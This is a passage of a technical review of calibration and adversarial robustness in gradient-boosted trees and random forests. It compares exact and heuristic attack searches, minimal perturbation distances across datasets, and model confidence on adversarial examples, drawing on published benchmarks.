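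A boosted-tree model can assign a probability of almost exactly 100% to a class that only 60% of its trees vote for. Suppose 1,000 trees have a weight of 0.1 each, and 600 vote for the positive class while 400 vote against it. The score is (600 − 400) × 0.1 = 20, which the logistic function turns into a probability of almost exactly 100%.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also trained boosted trees directly on log loss, which is closer to what XGBoost does today. This worked well with one-split trees, but full-sized trees soon separated the training classes completely, and their probabilities again moved towards 0 and 1. Their average log loss on new data was 0.499, against 0.380 for AdaBoost trees whose outputs had been recalibrated by fitting a correction curve to held-out data. So the often repeated finding that boosted trees are underconfident applies to AdaBoost's vote shares and shouldn't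 be carried over to XGBoost.

Recent measurements of XGBoost disagree, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how the models were set up. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ran 21 kinds of model on 30 two-class tables without tuning their settings. From those results, Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, calculated how often a statistical test detected miscalibration across 150 test sets:

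- XGBoost: 96.7%
- LightGBM, another boosting package: 80.7%
- CatBoost, a third: 40.0%

The average test statistic for random forests was near the borderline. Recalibrating XGBoost lowered its log loss by 12.6% on average, so its calibration errors were not trivial. The published figures use the absolute value of the test statistic, so we can't tell from them whether XGBoost was overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence is more likely, given how the score climbs in pure leaves.

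Tuned models appear much better calibrated. Berta and colleagues compared recalibration methods on 104 two-class tables, using the best settings found for each of eight kinds of model, most of them tree ensembles. No method consistently improved on the original probabilities. Tuning may not be the only reason. According to *V-ECE*, the stored predictions come from bagged models, which average several copies trained on different parts of the data, and averaging makes extreme probabilities less extreme.

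*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports the calibration slope, which shows the direction of miscalibration as well as its size. The slope is 1 when the model's log-odds are neither too extreme nor too moderate, and below 1 when the model is overconfident. For XGBoost, it was 1.00 to 1.02 on simulated data and 0.91 to 1.08 on a dataset of home-equity loans, so these models were close to calibrated, with small errors in both directions.

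Neither XGBoost nor random forests are consistently better calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports an error of 0.024 for XGBoost and 0.173 for a random forest when the data included uninformative features. This is consistent with useless splits pulling a forest's average towards the middle, although this measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence either. Shaker and Hüllermeier found average errors of 0.077 for tuned forests and 0.089 for tuned XGBoost over 30 datasets. I would not read much into that difference, because with 20 bins and small test sets, even a perfectly calibrated model gets a noticeable error by chance.

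Boosting on the log loss tends to produce overconfident models when the trees are large enough to fit chance patterns in the training data, but careful settings can remove most of this overconfidence. Forests tend to be underconfident when the classes are clearly separated but some trees are noisy. They become overconfident when the classes overlap, there are few features and the trees grow without a limit.

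### Why calibrated models can still be fooled

Even perfect calibration would not rule out adversarial examples, because calibration only concerns averages over groups of inputs. Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate this with a tree in which two leaves both give a probability of 1/4 for the positive class. Calibration requires only that a quarter of the inputs in the two leaves combined be positive. If the leaves receive equally many inputs, one could have no positives while half the inputs in the other are positive.

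Calibration is measured on ordinary inputs. Suppose a calibrated model gives 10,000 test inputs a confidence of 99%, so about 9,900 of its predictions are right and 100 are wrong. Now suppose each of the 9,900 correctly classified inputs has an altered copy 0.01 away that the model puts in the wrong class with 99% confidence. If such copies practically never occur in ordinary data, they don't affect the calibration measurement. But an attacker who submits only these copies will get a wrong prediction with 99% confidence every time.

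Recalibration does not stop the same small changes from fooling the model. Temperature scaling, a simple method, divides every score by the same number. Dividing by 2 turns a score of 4.6 into 2.3 and a confidence of 99% into 91%, but, like doubling the leaf values in the loan model, it does not move the boundary. The wrong answers do come with lower confidence, which may be useful to someone who reviews uncertain cases by hand.

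### The number of trees, their depth and the learning rate

More trees mean higher scores and more thresholds. A higher score forces an attacker to switch more leaves, but more thresholds give the attacker more leaves to switch within a short distance. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, and Chen and colleagues found that it varied by dataset. In an appendix, they cut off single boosting runs after various numbers of trees and measured the average largest-change distance at which an attack fooled the model. The figures below are for ordinary training.

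| Dataset | Features | Number of trees | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 20 → 200 | 0.033 → 0.072 |
| webspam (spam web pages) | 254 | 10 → 100 | 0.010 → 0.024 |
| Sensorless (motor faults) | 48 | 3 → 30 | 0.022 → 0.023 |
| covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 20 → 200 | 0.066 → 0.055 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 8 | 20 → 200 | 0.057 → 0.052 |

The distance more than doubled on the two datasets with the most features, barely changed on one of the others, and fell on the remaining two. This may be because, with many features, new trees can use features that earlier trees didn't, so no small group of thresholds decides the result. With only eight features, new thresholds have to be on the same few features as the old ones. Five datasets are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

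Comparing average distances across model sizes calls for caution for two further reasons. First, the attack finds a change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. For the cod-rna model with 80 trees, the attack's average was 0.053, while an exact search gave 0.034. If the attack does worse on larger models, that could explain part of an apparent gain in distance. Second, the averages cover only correctly classified inputs, and this set changes as the model grows. On covtype, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.0%. The inputs that a model learns to classify correctly only late in training may well be closest to the boundary, and including them would lower the average even if no other input had become easier to attack.

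Deeper trees can compare each input with more thresholds. In a tree of depth 4, an input passes at most four comparisons, so 80 such trees compare it with at most 320 thresholds. Spread equally over eight features, that is 40 per feature, or one every 0.025 if they were evenly spaced over a range of length 1. Doubling the depth could double the number of thresholds.

Shallow trees were a poor substitute for robust training on MNIST. Chen and colleagues tried various depths and numbers of trees, and no combination brought ordinary models near the distances they achieved by changing the split rule. Their appendix heading, "Reducing Depth Does Not Improve Robustness", slightly overstates the result, since the comparison covers one image dataset and doesn't rule out a smaller effect of depth. When there were few trees, reducing their depth also lowered accuracy considerably.

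Switching from boosting to a forest made more difference in one comparison. Chen and colleagues trained one boosted model and one random forest, each with 1,000 trees of depth 4, to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Exact searches gave average distances of 0.064 for the boosted model and 0.121 for the forest. The forest was slightly less accurate, at 98.3% against 99.8%.

The learning rate is the least understood of these settings. Chen and colleagues did not vary it in their appendix, so we have to guess its effect from the formulas. At a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the leaf of 100 positive examples needs about 49 trees to reach 99%, up from 16. Each tree contributes less, so an attacker has to change the output of more trees, but there are also about three times as many trees with thresholds to cross. The boundary hardly moves if the extra trees reuse the old thresholds, but it could move closer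 or farther away if they add new ones. An experiment could settle this by training models at several learning rates until they reach the same confidence, then measuring their exact boundary distances.

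## How small the successful changes are on images and tables

A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a search for the smallest change that flips a prediction has a finite number of cases to check. Each case is a list of leaves, one per tree, and covers infinitely many inputs. Devos and colleagues call such a list an output configuration.

The loan model from the earlier sections has three trees with three leaves each, which makes 27 lists, but ten of these are impossible. For example, tree 1's −0.4 leaf requires a debt of at least 0.50 and tree 2's +1.5 leaf requires a debt below 0.33, so no applicant can reach both. Of the 17 possible lists, 11 give a negative score and so flip the prediction. The nearest altered application for each of these 11 keeps every feature that already meets the leaves' conditions and moves the others just far enough to meet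 them.

Under the largest-change norm, the closest of the 11 needs an income just below 0.60 and a time at address just below 0.44, which gives the distance of 0.02 found earlier. If size instead means the number of features changed, one feature is enough. Raising the debt alone by 0.20, to 0.50, switches two trees and brings the score to −0.5.

Checking every list works for three small trees. But fifty trees with 32 leaves each have about 10^75 lists, so a practical search has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

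### The exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and every constraint is a linear equation or inequality. General-purpose solvers for such problems can prove that no better solution exists.

The program has one yes-or-no variable for each distinct threshold, equal to 1 if the altered feature is below it. In the loan model, income has two thresholds, with variables $p_{0.25}$ and $p_{0.60}$. An income below 0.25 is also below 0.60, so the program needs the rule

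$$p_{0.25} \le p_{0.60}$$

Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf. For tree 1, let $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$ stand for the leaves with values −1.6, +1.7 and −0.4, and let $q_{0.50}$ be 1 if the debt is below 0.50. The rules are

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 = 1, \qquad l_1 = p_{0.60}, \qquad l_2 \le q_{0.50}, \qquad l_3 \le 1 - q_{0.50}$$

Together, these rules keep the leaf variables consistent with the thresholds, so the solver cannot combine leaves that no single input could reach together. Another rule changes the prediction by requiring the chosen leaf values to sum to zero or less across all trees.

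The last part is the size of the change. The applicant's income of 0.62 has to fall by 0.02 to cross the first threshold and by another 0.35 to cross the second, so the change in income is

$$0.02\,p_{0.60} + 0.35\,p_{0.25}$$

The other features get similar expressions. For the largest-change norm, the program adds a variable $b$ that must be at least as large as every feature's change, and the solver minimizes $b$.

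The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This version is quick to solve, and its answer is a lower bound on the distance of any solution that uses only 0s and 1s. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves both, and continues branching. It drops any branch whose lower bound is greater than the distance of a solution it has already found.

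Kantchelian and colleagues also show how to add rules about which inputs make sense. For instance, if five yes-or-no columns record a single choice among five options, the program can require exactly one of them to be 1.

### Why no method is fast in every case

The proof that the problem is NP-complete converts a logic problem called 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. Exactly one path through each tree corresponds to the clause being false.

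With 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has value −13, and every other leaf has value +1. An assignment that satisfies every clause scores +13. If any clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble can therefore produce a positive score only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could always quickly determine whether an ensemble can produce a positive score would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Finding the *nearest* input with a changed prediction is at least as hard as determining whether one exists.

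This result applies to worst-case ensembles. Trained ones may be much easier, though the difficulty varies widely. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports timings for the exact search on XGBoost models under the largest-change norm. The search took about a hundredth of a second per input for a model with four trees, 29 seconds for one with 1,000 trees of depth 4, and 52 minutes for one with only 300 trees, but of depth 8.

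### A faster search, one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues' own method is faster but lacks the guarantee. It starts from an altered input that already fools the model, usually one far from the original. It then checks lists of leaves that differ from the current list in a single tree, keeps those that still fool the model, and moves to the one closest to the original. The search ends when no such step brings it closer.

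The method needs to check only a few trees at each step, because switching a tree's leaf can help only if that leaf limits how close the altered input can come to the original. On the ten-digit MNIST model, the method examined about 370 neighbouring lists per step and stopped after about 160 steps.

In the loan model, the search can miss the smallest change. Suppose it starts from the application with the debt raised to 0.50, at a distance of 0.20. Switching tree 1 to its low-income leaf allows the debt to come back down to 0.33, and the distance falls to 0.03. From there, switching any single leaf either restores the original prediction or fails to reduce the distance. The search stops at 0.03, although the true minimum is 0.02. Reaching it would require switching two trees at once, tree 2 back to its favourable leaf and tree 3 to its unfavourable one.

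Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using 20 random starting points and by nudging features at random once the search gets stuck. The table gives their average distances for normally trained XGBoost models under the largest-change norm. Sign-OPT is a general attack that searches along the decision boundary using only the predicted class.

| Dataset | Features | Exact | Leaf by leaf | Sign-OPT | Exact search, time per input |
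|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.083 | 0.08 s |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.258 | 0.01 s |
| ijcnn1 (engine data) | 22 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 7 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 52 min |
| covtype | 54 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 10 min |
| webspam | 254 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 28 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.480 | 29 s |
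| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 6 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 784 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.155 | 15 min |

The leaf-by-leaf search never needed more than 0.4 seconds per input. On the tables it was at most 25% above the exact value, but on the two ten-class image models it was about twice as high. (For the four slowest models, the exact averages cover 50 inputs and the others 500, so those ratios are approximate.)

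### How a weak attack misleads

Ordinary attacks can miss the smallest successful change, so the distances they give are upper bounds, and a poor attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Verification methods give lower bounds by proving that no change below a certain size can succeed. For the ten-digit MNIST model, the lower bound was 0.011 and the leaf-by-leaf result was 0.029. Together they bracket the exact value of 0.014 without the slow search needed to find it.

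The gap can be large. In 2019, Chen and colleagues attacked a boosted model for handwritten 2s and 6s with an earlier attack of the same kind as Sign-OPT. The attack gave an average distance of 0.168, while the exact search gave 0.064. On their breast-cancer model, the same attack gave 0.215 and the exact search gave 0.201, a difference of only 7%. Because the error varies this much, no standard correction factor would correct such figures.

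In Zhang and colleagues' results, the error depends heavily on the number of features. Sign-OPT overestimated the distance by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 on the datasets with up to 54 features, and by a factor of 7 to 16 on those with 254 or more. This difference is enough to reverse comparisons between images and tables. Sign-OPT's estimates suggest that the ten-digit MNIST model withstands changes more than twice as large as the diabetes model does (0.195 against 0.083), but the exact distances show that the diabetes model withstands changes four times as large as the MNIST model does.

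ZOO, the slope-estimating attack that hardly fooled XGBoost in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, shows how far this can go. That paper, from July 2026, measures a model by its "robustness index", the average accuracy under attack as the permitted change grows from zero to a maximum:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

In these tests, the attacks could change each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations. A model that the attack never fools gets an index equal to its ordinary accuracy. On a dataset of phishing websites, XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.981. Its index was 0.980 under ZOO, 0.653 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted class, and 0.362 under Square Attack, the random search guided by the model's scores.

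Giving ZOO more computing time by raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's index on the phishing data. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the average gap between ZOO and Square Attack was between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of four security datasets.

Which model looked better also depended on the attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored higher than the random forest under ZOO (0.980 against 0.915) but far lower under Square Attack (0.362 against 0.793). Even the Square Attack scores are optimistic, because the attack had only 150 tries per input and an exact search might have found more successful changes.

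### Trees against other models on handwritten digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues used exact distances for trees to compare them with other models. They trained seven kinds of model on 11,876 images of handwritten 2s and 6s and tested them on 1,990 more. The seven were the boosted trees, the forest, two linear models, a model built from many linear pieces, a small neural network and an RBF support vector machine. For 100 test images that all seven classified correctly, they searched for the smallest successful change under each of the four norms.

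The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4 and an error rate of 0.25%, which is five wrong images out of 1,990. The forest had 80 much deeper trees and got four wrong, an error rate of 0.20%. The neural network and the RBF machine also made five errors each, while the two linear models made about 30. Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings by its errors on the test images themselves, so these error rates are all slightly too low, but both tree models were still accurate. Yet under every norm they were easier to fool than all the other models, including the linear ones.

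Chen and colleagues later trained a boosted model with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate, and calculated the exact size of the smallest changes that would fool it. Besides the 0.064 under the largest-change norm, the average was 0.182 by Euclidean length and 0.721 by the sum of changes. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 by that last measure, so an attacker could, on average, fool the model with a smaller total change than that.

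Kantchelian and colleagues trained two linear models, one with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and one with a penalty that spreads the weight over many pixels. The first was considerably easier to fool, which they attributed to its large weights on a few pixels. A boosted model can concentrate its score in a similar way if many of its trees test the same pixel, which may help explain why small changes can fool it.

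The comparison covers one pair of digits and one trained model of each kind. It shows that very accurate tree ensembles can be unusually fragile, but it provides little evidence about how often they are, or about data other than images.

### Typical distances on eight datasets

Devos and colleagues made a wider set of exact measurements in 2022. They trained XGBoost models and random forests on six tables and two pairs of image classes, using the same number of trees and maximum depth for both. They split each dataset into five parts and held out each part in turn. For 500 correctly classified inputs from each held-out part, they found the closest adversarial example under the largest-change norm. The table shows the median minimal perturbation, averaged over the five parts.

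| Dataset | Features | Trees (depth) | XGBoost | Forest | Accuracy, XGBoost / forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme (speech sounds) | 5 | 20 (6) | 0.032 | 0.056 | 88% / 86% |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 50 (5) | 0.017 | 0.036 | 99% / 93% |
| higgs | 33 | 100 (8) | 0.0051 | 0.012 | 85% / 83% |
| covtype | 54 | 80 (6) | 0.014 | 0.080 | 89% / 76% |
| spambase (spam emails) | 57 | 20 (5) | 0.0021 | 0.0026 | 95% / 92% |
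| webspam | 254 | 50 (5) | 0.0014 | 0.0041 | 99% / 93% |
| MNIST, 2 or 4 | 784 | 50 (5) | 0.032 | 0.0098 | 99% / 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or coat | 784 | 50 (5) | 0.016 | 0.040 | 87% / 84% |

XGBoost classifies 99% of pages in the webspam dataset correctly, but an attacker can flip about half of those correct predictions without changing any feature by more than 0.14% of its range. Making the model confidently wrong usually requires a larger change.

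XGBoost was easier to fool than the forest on seven of the eight datasets, though only slightly on spambase. The forests were also less accurate on every dataset. On covtype, fooling the forest took a change almost six times as large, but the forest's accuracy was 13 percentage points lower. Some of the forests' apparent robustness may therefore come from fitting the data less closely.

MNIST is an exception because the forest was easier to fool there. Its median was 0.0098, less than a third of XGBoost's 0.032, and the two models were almost equally accurate. In their exact results, Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal for all ten digits, with an average of 0.009 for a forest and 0.014 for boosted trees, and a smaller reversal on ijcnn1. But when they used only MNIST's 2s and 6s, the boosted model was easier to fool, as Chen and colleagues had also found.

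The number 0.0098 equals 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, which is where a threshold halfway between levels 2 and 3 would lie. This suggests that many of the forest's nodes may test whether a pixel is completely black. Training considers only a random subset of the pixels at each node, so it may often select such a test when no better pixel is available. Slightly brightening the whole background would then switch the outputs of many trees at once. Counting the forest's thresholds near zero would show whether this explanation is right.

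### What the type of data explains

The three smallest XGBoost distances, on webspam, spambase and higgs, are all for tabular datasets. But another tabular dataset, phoneme, ties with the image dataset MNIST for the largest distance, and ijcnn1 and covtype are close to Fashion-MNIST. Several other differences between the datasets could produce this pattern, so these results are weak evidence that tabular models are more fragile than image models.

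One is scaling, because a few extreme values can stretch a feature's range, as the 5-million-euro income did in the loan table. If a word makes up 10% of one email but less than 0.5% of almost all the others, a change of 0.0021 is about 4% of the range that ordinary emails occupy. If spambase has many such features, its figure makes the model look too fragile compared with a model whose features fill their ranges evenly.

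Across the six tables, XGBoost's distance also shrinks as the number of features grows, from 0.032 with five features to 0.0014 with 254. Only higgs and covtype are out of order. This fits the earlier argument that extra features give an attacker more nearby thresholds to choose from when the features' evidence partly cancels out. The image datasets don't fit the pattern, even though they have the most features. For MNIST, this may be because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which leaves wide gaps for thresholds to fall into.

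Kantchelian and colleagues note that tree software usually puts the threshold for a yes-or-no feature at 0.5, so a change of 0.014 cannot push a value across it. Most of covtype's 54 features are of this kind, which leaves an attacker limited to tiny changes with only the others to use.

Model settings matter as well. Devos and colleagues used between 20 and 100 trees, depths from 5 to 8 and learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the dataset. Three boosted models of MNIST digits show how much the task and the settings can do together:

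- 2 or 6, with 1,000 trees of depth 4: an average of 0.065
- 2 or 4, with 50 trees of depth 5: a median of 0.032
- all ten digits, with 200 trees per class of depth 8: an average of 0.014

Averages and medians are not directly comparable, since a few very distant inputs can raise an average. Even so, the spread within this one set of images is almost a factor of five, which is larger than the difference between MNIST and phoneme, ijcnn1 or covtype in the table above.

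The type of data therefore explains little by itself. Tree settings alone can't easily explain why the webspam distances are less than a tenth of the image distances, because the webspam model had the same number and depth of trees as the two image models. Scaling and the number of features remain possible reasons. To separate them, someone could remeasure the same trained models with each feature's change divided by its typical spread instead of its full range.

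### Neural networks and foundation models for tables

The 2016 result that trees are the easiest models to fool does not clearly hold for tables. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked XGBoost, a random forest, five neural networks designed for tables and two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The data were credit applications, phishing addresses and intensive-care records. The altered records had to obey rules about which combinations of values are possible. The size limit on changes was a generous 0.5, so the experiment measures how often an attack succeeds rather than the smallest change that works.

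The table gives the percentage of positive cases each model still recognised under attack, with the percentage before the attack in brackets. STG was the most robust of the five networks and TabNet the weakest overall.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10.3 (67.9) | 16.3 (97.4) | 35.7 (80.4) |
| Random forest | 27.5 (64.6) | 48.3 (95.9) | 11.0 (49.3) |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0 (59.7) | 25.2 (97.1) | 30.8 (70.7) |
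| TabICL | 10.2 (59.6) | 20.2 (96.7) | 30.5 (75.5) |
| STG | 52.6 (66.0) | 56.9 (93.3) | 63.6 (77.6) |
| TabNet | 0.3 (67.5) | 9.1 (93.4) | 5.5 (79.7) |

XGBoost did badly, but four of the five networks did worse on the credit data, as did three on the phishing data and one on the intensive-care data. The foundation models were close to XGBoost on all three, so pretraining on large numbers of synthetic tables gave them no obvious protection.

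The attack was not equally strong against every model. Against the networks and foundation models, it combined a slope-based method with a genetic search, which breeds and selects altered records over many rounds. Trees have no useful slopes, so only the genetic search could work on them. Djilani and colleagues' results suggest that this made the forest look more robust than it was. The direct attack reduced the forest to 27.5% on the credit data, but altered records made to fool one of the neural networks, VIME, reduced it to 6.5%. Those records were within the size limit, so 27.5% was far from the worst case.

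*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also tested a neural network on two of its datasets. On network-traffic data, the network's robustness index was 0.692 under the stronger of its two attacks, compared with 0.299 for XGBoost and 0.184 for the forest under Square Attack. This resembles the 2016 ranking. On the phishing data, the network's 0.610 was between XGBoost's 0.362 and the forest's 0.793. In this study, the network may look more robust than it is, since it faced only two simple slope-based attacks. When the researchers increased the step size of one attack, the network's index on the traffic data fell from 0.761 to 0.674.

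It would be fairer to compare trees and networks using exact distances on the same tables, but these are hard to find, as they were even for the small neural network of 2016. Nine of the credit data's rules for valid records are non-linear, so a mixed-integer linear program cannot include them directly, even when the model is a tree ensemble.

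## How the size of a change relates to confidence before and after it

The median distances in the previous section measure how far an input has to move before the prediction flips. They don't measure the model's confidence in the right answer before the flip or in the wrong answer after it. A bank that sends uncertain loan decisions to a human reviewer assumes that a prediction with 99% confidence is harder to overturn than one with 70%, and that a prediction changed by tampering will look uncertain.

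### Do confident predictions need larger changes?

More confident predictions probably do take larger changes to flip on average, but no one seems to have published a measurement for tree ensembles. The test would be simple. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) describes it for neural networks and calls a model "margin-consistent" if ranking inputs by score margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. Few models will meet this perfectly, so the paper uses the Kendall rank correlation to measure how close a model comes. This is the share of pairs of test inputs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs agree.

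A tree ensemble can't be perfectly margin-consistent, because inputs that reach the same leaves have equal margins but can have different distances. The rank correlation between margin and distance could still be high. Devos and colleagues could have calculated it from the exact distances they found for 500 inputs in each of five folds on eight datasets, but they reported medians instead.

There is reason to expect that more confident predictions take larger changes to flip. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that, for any classifier, a change that flips the prediction must move the scores enough to cover the original margin. In a two-class boosted model, the score must fall by at least 4.6 if confidence starts at 99%, and by at least 0.85 if it starts at 70%. A larger fall usually takes more leaf switches, and more switches usually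 take a larger change to the input, except where many thresholds lie close together.

The phoneme figures show that confident predictions close to the boundary can be common. Average confidence on ordinary inputs was 99.2%, so at most about 17% of those inputs can have had a confidence below 95%, or the average would have been lower. About half of XGBoost's correct predictions on this dataset flip with a change of 0.032 or less. Even if every low-confidence input belonged to that half, roughly 30% of the correctly classified inputs would still have both a confidence of at least 95% and a boundary within 0.032. (This assumes that the average describes XGBoost. The paper doesn't say which type of model it comes from, and for the forest the distance would be 0.056.)

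Some researchers use a model's confidence to estimate how close an input is to the decision boundary. *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals* (2026), which adjusts the weight of each tree in a random forest, measures closeness by the forest's predicted probability. That may work well for the paper's purpose of predicting ordinary inputs more accurately, but it assumes that confidence reflects closeness, which still needs testing.

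*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this relationship. It studies how precisely each feature's contribution to a prediction can be determined. In random forests, these contributions tended to be less certain when the model was less confident. Less confident predictions were therefore more fragile in this sense, but the paper did not measure how large a change would flip them.

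Comparisons between models can't settle the question either. XGBoost is often more confident than a forest and was easier to fool on seven of the eight datasets. When Chen and colleagues added trees to their covtype model, its accuracy rose and its average distance fell. Both results suggest that a more confident model can have closer boundaries, but the inputs that either model classifies more confidently could still be harder to flip than its other inputs.

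### Why the closest adversarial example is an unsure one

The exact search finds the smallest change that brings the sum of the leaf values to zero or less. A score of −5 is no better than −0.1, so the search stops as soon as the prediction flips.

How far past zero the score lands depends on the last step. At any smaller size the prediction is still correct, so the score is still positive just before the final threshold. If crossing that threshold lowers the score by $J$, the score afterwards is above $-J$, and the confidence in the wrong class is below

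$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-J)}$$

A step of 0.1 gives at most 52.5% confidence, and a step of 1 gives at most 73%. If several thresholds lie at exactly the same distance, $J$ is their combined effect. A large model made of many small steps will therefore have very low confidence in its prediction for its closest adversarial example. But the loan model has only three trees, and its last step takes the score from 1.7 to −1.6, which gives 83% confidence in default.

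A slightly larger change can be enough to make the model confident in the wrong answer. Under the largest-change norm, a bigger budget lets every feature move further at once, and each may reach new thresholds. In the loan model, a budget of just over 0.02 lets income and time at address cross their thresholds. At 0.03, debt can cross its threshold too, the score falls to −4.6, and the model is 99% confident in the wrong class.

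Suppose the thresholds that help the attacker are evenly spread, so that each extra 0.001 of budget lowers the worst reachable score by the same amount. A model whose score starts at +4.6 and reaches zero at some distance would then reach −4.6 at twice that distance, where it would be as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. This is only a rough rule, because real thresholds are not evenly spread and the score can't fall below the sum of the trees' lowest leaves, but it helps explain why doubling a tiny change can matter so much.

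### The experiment with larger budgets

Devos and colleagues tested this in 2022 on the same eight datasets and five folds, with XGBoost, random forests and GROOT, a method that trains forests with a split rule meant to withstand shifted features. For each model, they made three sets of adversarial examples, each from 500 randomly selected test inputs that the model had classified correctly:

- the closest adversarial example for each input
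- examples with changes of up to twice the median minimal perturbation
- examples with changes of up to five times that median

That comes to 180,000 altered inputs. The budgets are the same for every input in a set, so an input whose boundary is more than twice the median distance away can't appear in the twofold set.

The searches behind these sets also have different aims. For the closest examples, the aim is the smallest change, while for the larger budgets, the search tool, Veritas, looks for the altered input with the highest wrong-class probability. Confident errors require both the larger budget and the new aim. A search for the smallest change would return the same unsure example even with a larger budget, and a search for the highest wrong-class probability can't find a confident error if the budget barely reaches the decision boundary.

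To measure how unsure a model is, the paper uses a quantity it calls ambiguity:

$$\text{ambiguity} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

where $p$ is the probability of the positive class. Ambiguity is 1 when the model is undecided and 0 when it is certain. The confidence is 1 minus half the ambiguity, so averages convert directly. The paper gives these averages for phoneme:

| Inputs | Mean ambiguity | Mean confidence |
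|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test inputs | 0.017 | 99.2% |
| Closest adversarial examples | 0.68 | 66% |
| Changes of up to five times the median | 0.008 | 99.6% |

The model was therefore slightly more confident about the altered inputs in the last row than about real ones.

Phoneme is probably an extreme case. None of the three types of model was more than 88% accurate on it, so an average confidence of 99.2% was already far too high. A model that is nearly certain almost everywhere will also be nearly certain on the far side of a boundary. The changes were also large. For XGBoost, five times the median is 0.16, so each of the five features could move by 16% of its range. Devos and colleagues note that some of these examples lie very far from the training data, and it is less obvious that such a large change leaves the correct label unchanged. On webspam, by contrast, five times XGBoost's median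 is only 0.007.

Ambiguity separated the closest adversarial examples from ordinary inputs well on all eight datasets and for all three types of model, but it generally became less useful as the changes grew. The measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered input has higher ambiguity than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the phoneme dataset, the AUC fell below 0.5 for the larger changes, which means the ordinary inputs tended to have higher ambiguity than the altered ones.

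The paper's appendix shows the same progression in four images of handwritten 2s and 4s and four of pullovers and coats. For each type of model, it shows the original and the closest, twofold and fivefold versions, with the model's probability under each. The probabilities for the closest versions are near 0.5. For the fivefold versions, XGBoost is very confident in the wrong class, although the altered pixels are hard to see in the 4s and in all the clothing images. According to the appendix, XGBoost needed the smallest changes overall. That fits the clothing medians but not the digit medians, where the forest was easier to fool.

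A search for confident errors says little about how small a successful change can be. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, ran both kinds of search on ten datasets. The table gives the average size of the changes to XGBoost models for four of them. (The MNIST task here was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.)

| Dataset | Closest example | Most confident error found | Largest change allowed |
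|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.291 | 0.3 |
| covtype | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| higgs | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.08 |
| webspam | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.04 |

On all ten datasets, and for both forests and XGBoost, the confidence search used between 90% and 98% of its budget on average, because it doesn't minimize the size of the change. So where it found a confident error at a distance of 0.291, there may be another at a fraction of that distance.

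Cascioli and colleagues also ran the searches with most features frozen, and the results suggest that confident errors on images depend on changes to many pixels. With only about 5% of the MNIST pixels allowed to change, the search could still fool XGBoost on most of the images where the full search succeeded, but the model's confidence in the wrong class was 17 percentage points lower on average. On Fashion-MNIST, with about 10% of the pixels allowed to change, it was 32 points lower. Limiting the exact search in the same way changed confidence on Fashion-MNIST by only 2 points, as expected when the examples are all near the boundary.

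### Models that stay unsure

For larger changes, ambiguity still picked out most of the altered inputs on ijcnn1 and on the handwritten 2s and 4s when the model was a random forest or a GROOT forest, but not when it was XGBoost.

Part of the reason may be how forests calculate probabilities, since a forest can be 99% confident in the wrong class only if almost every tree is wrong.

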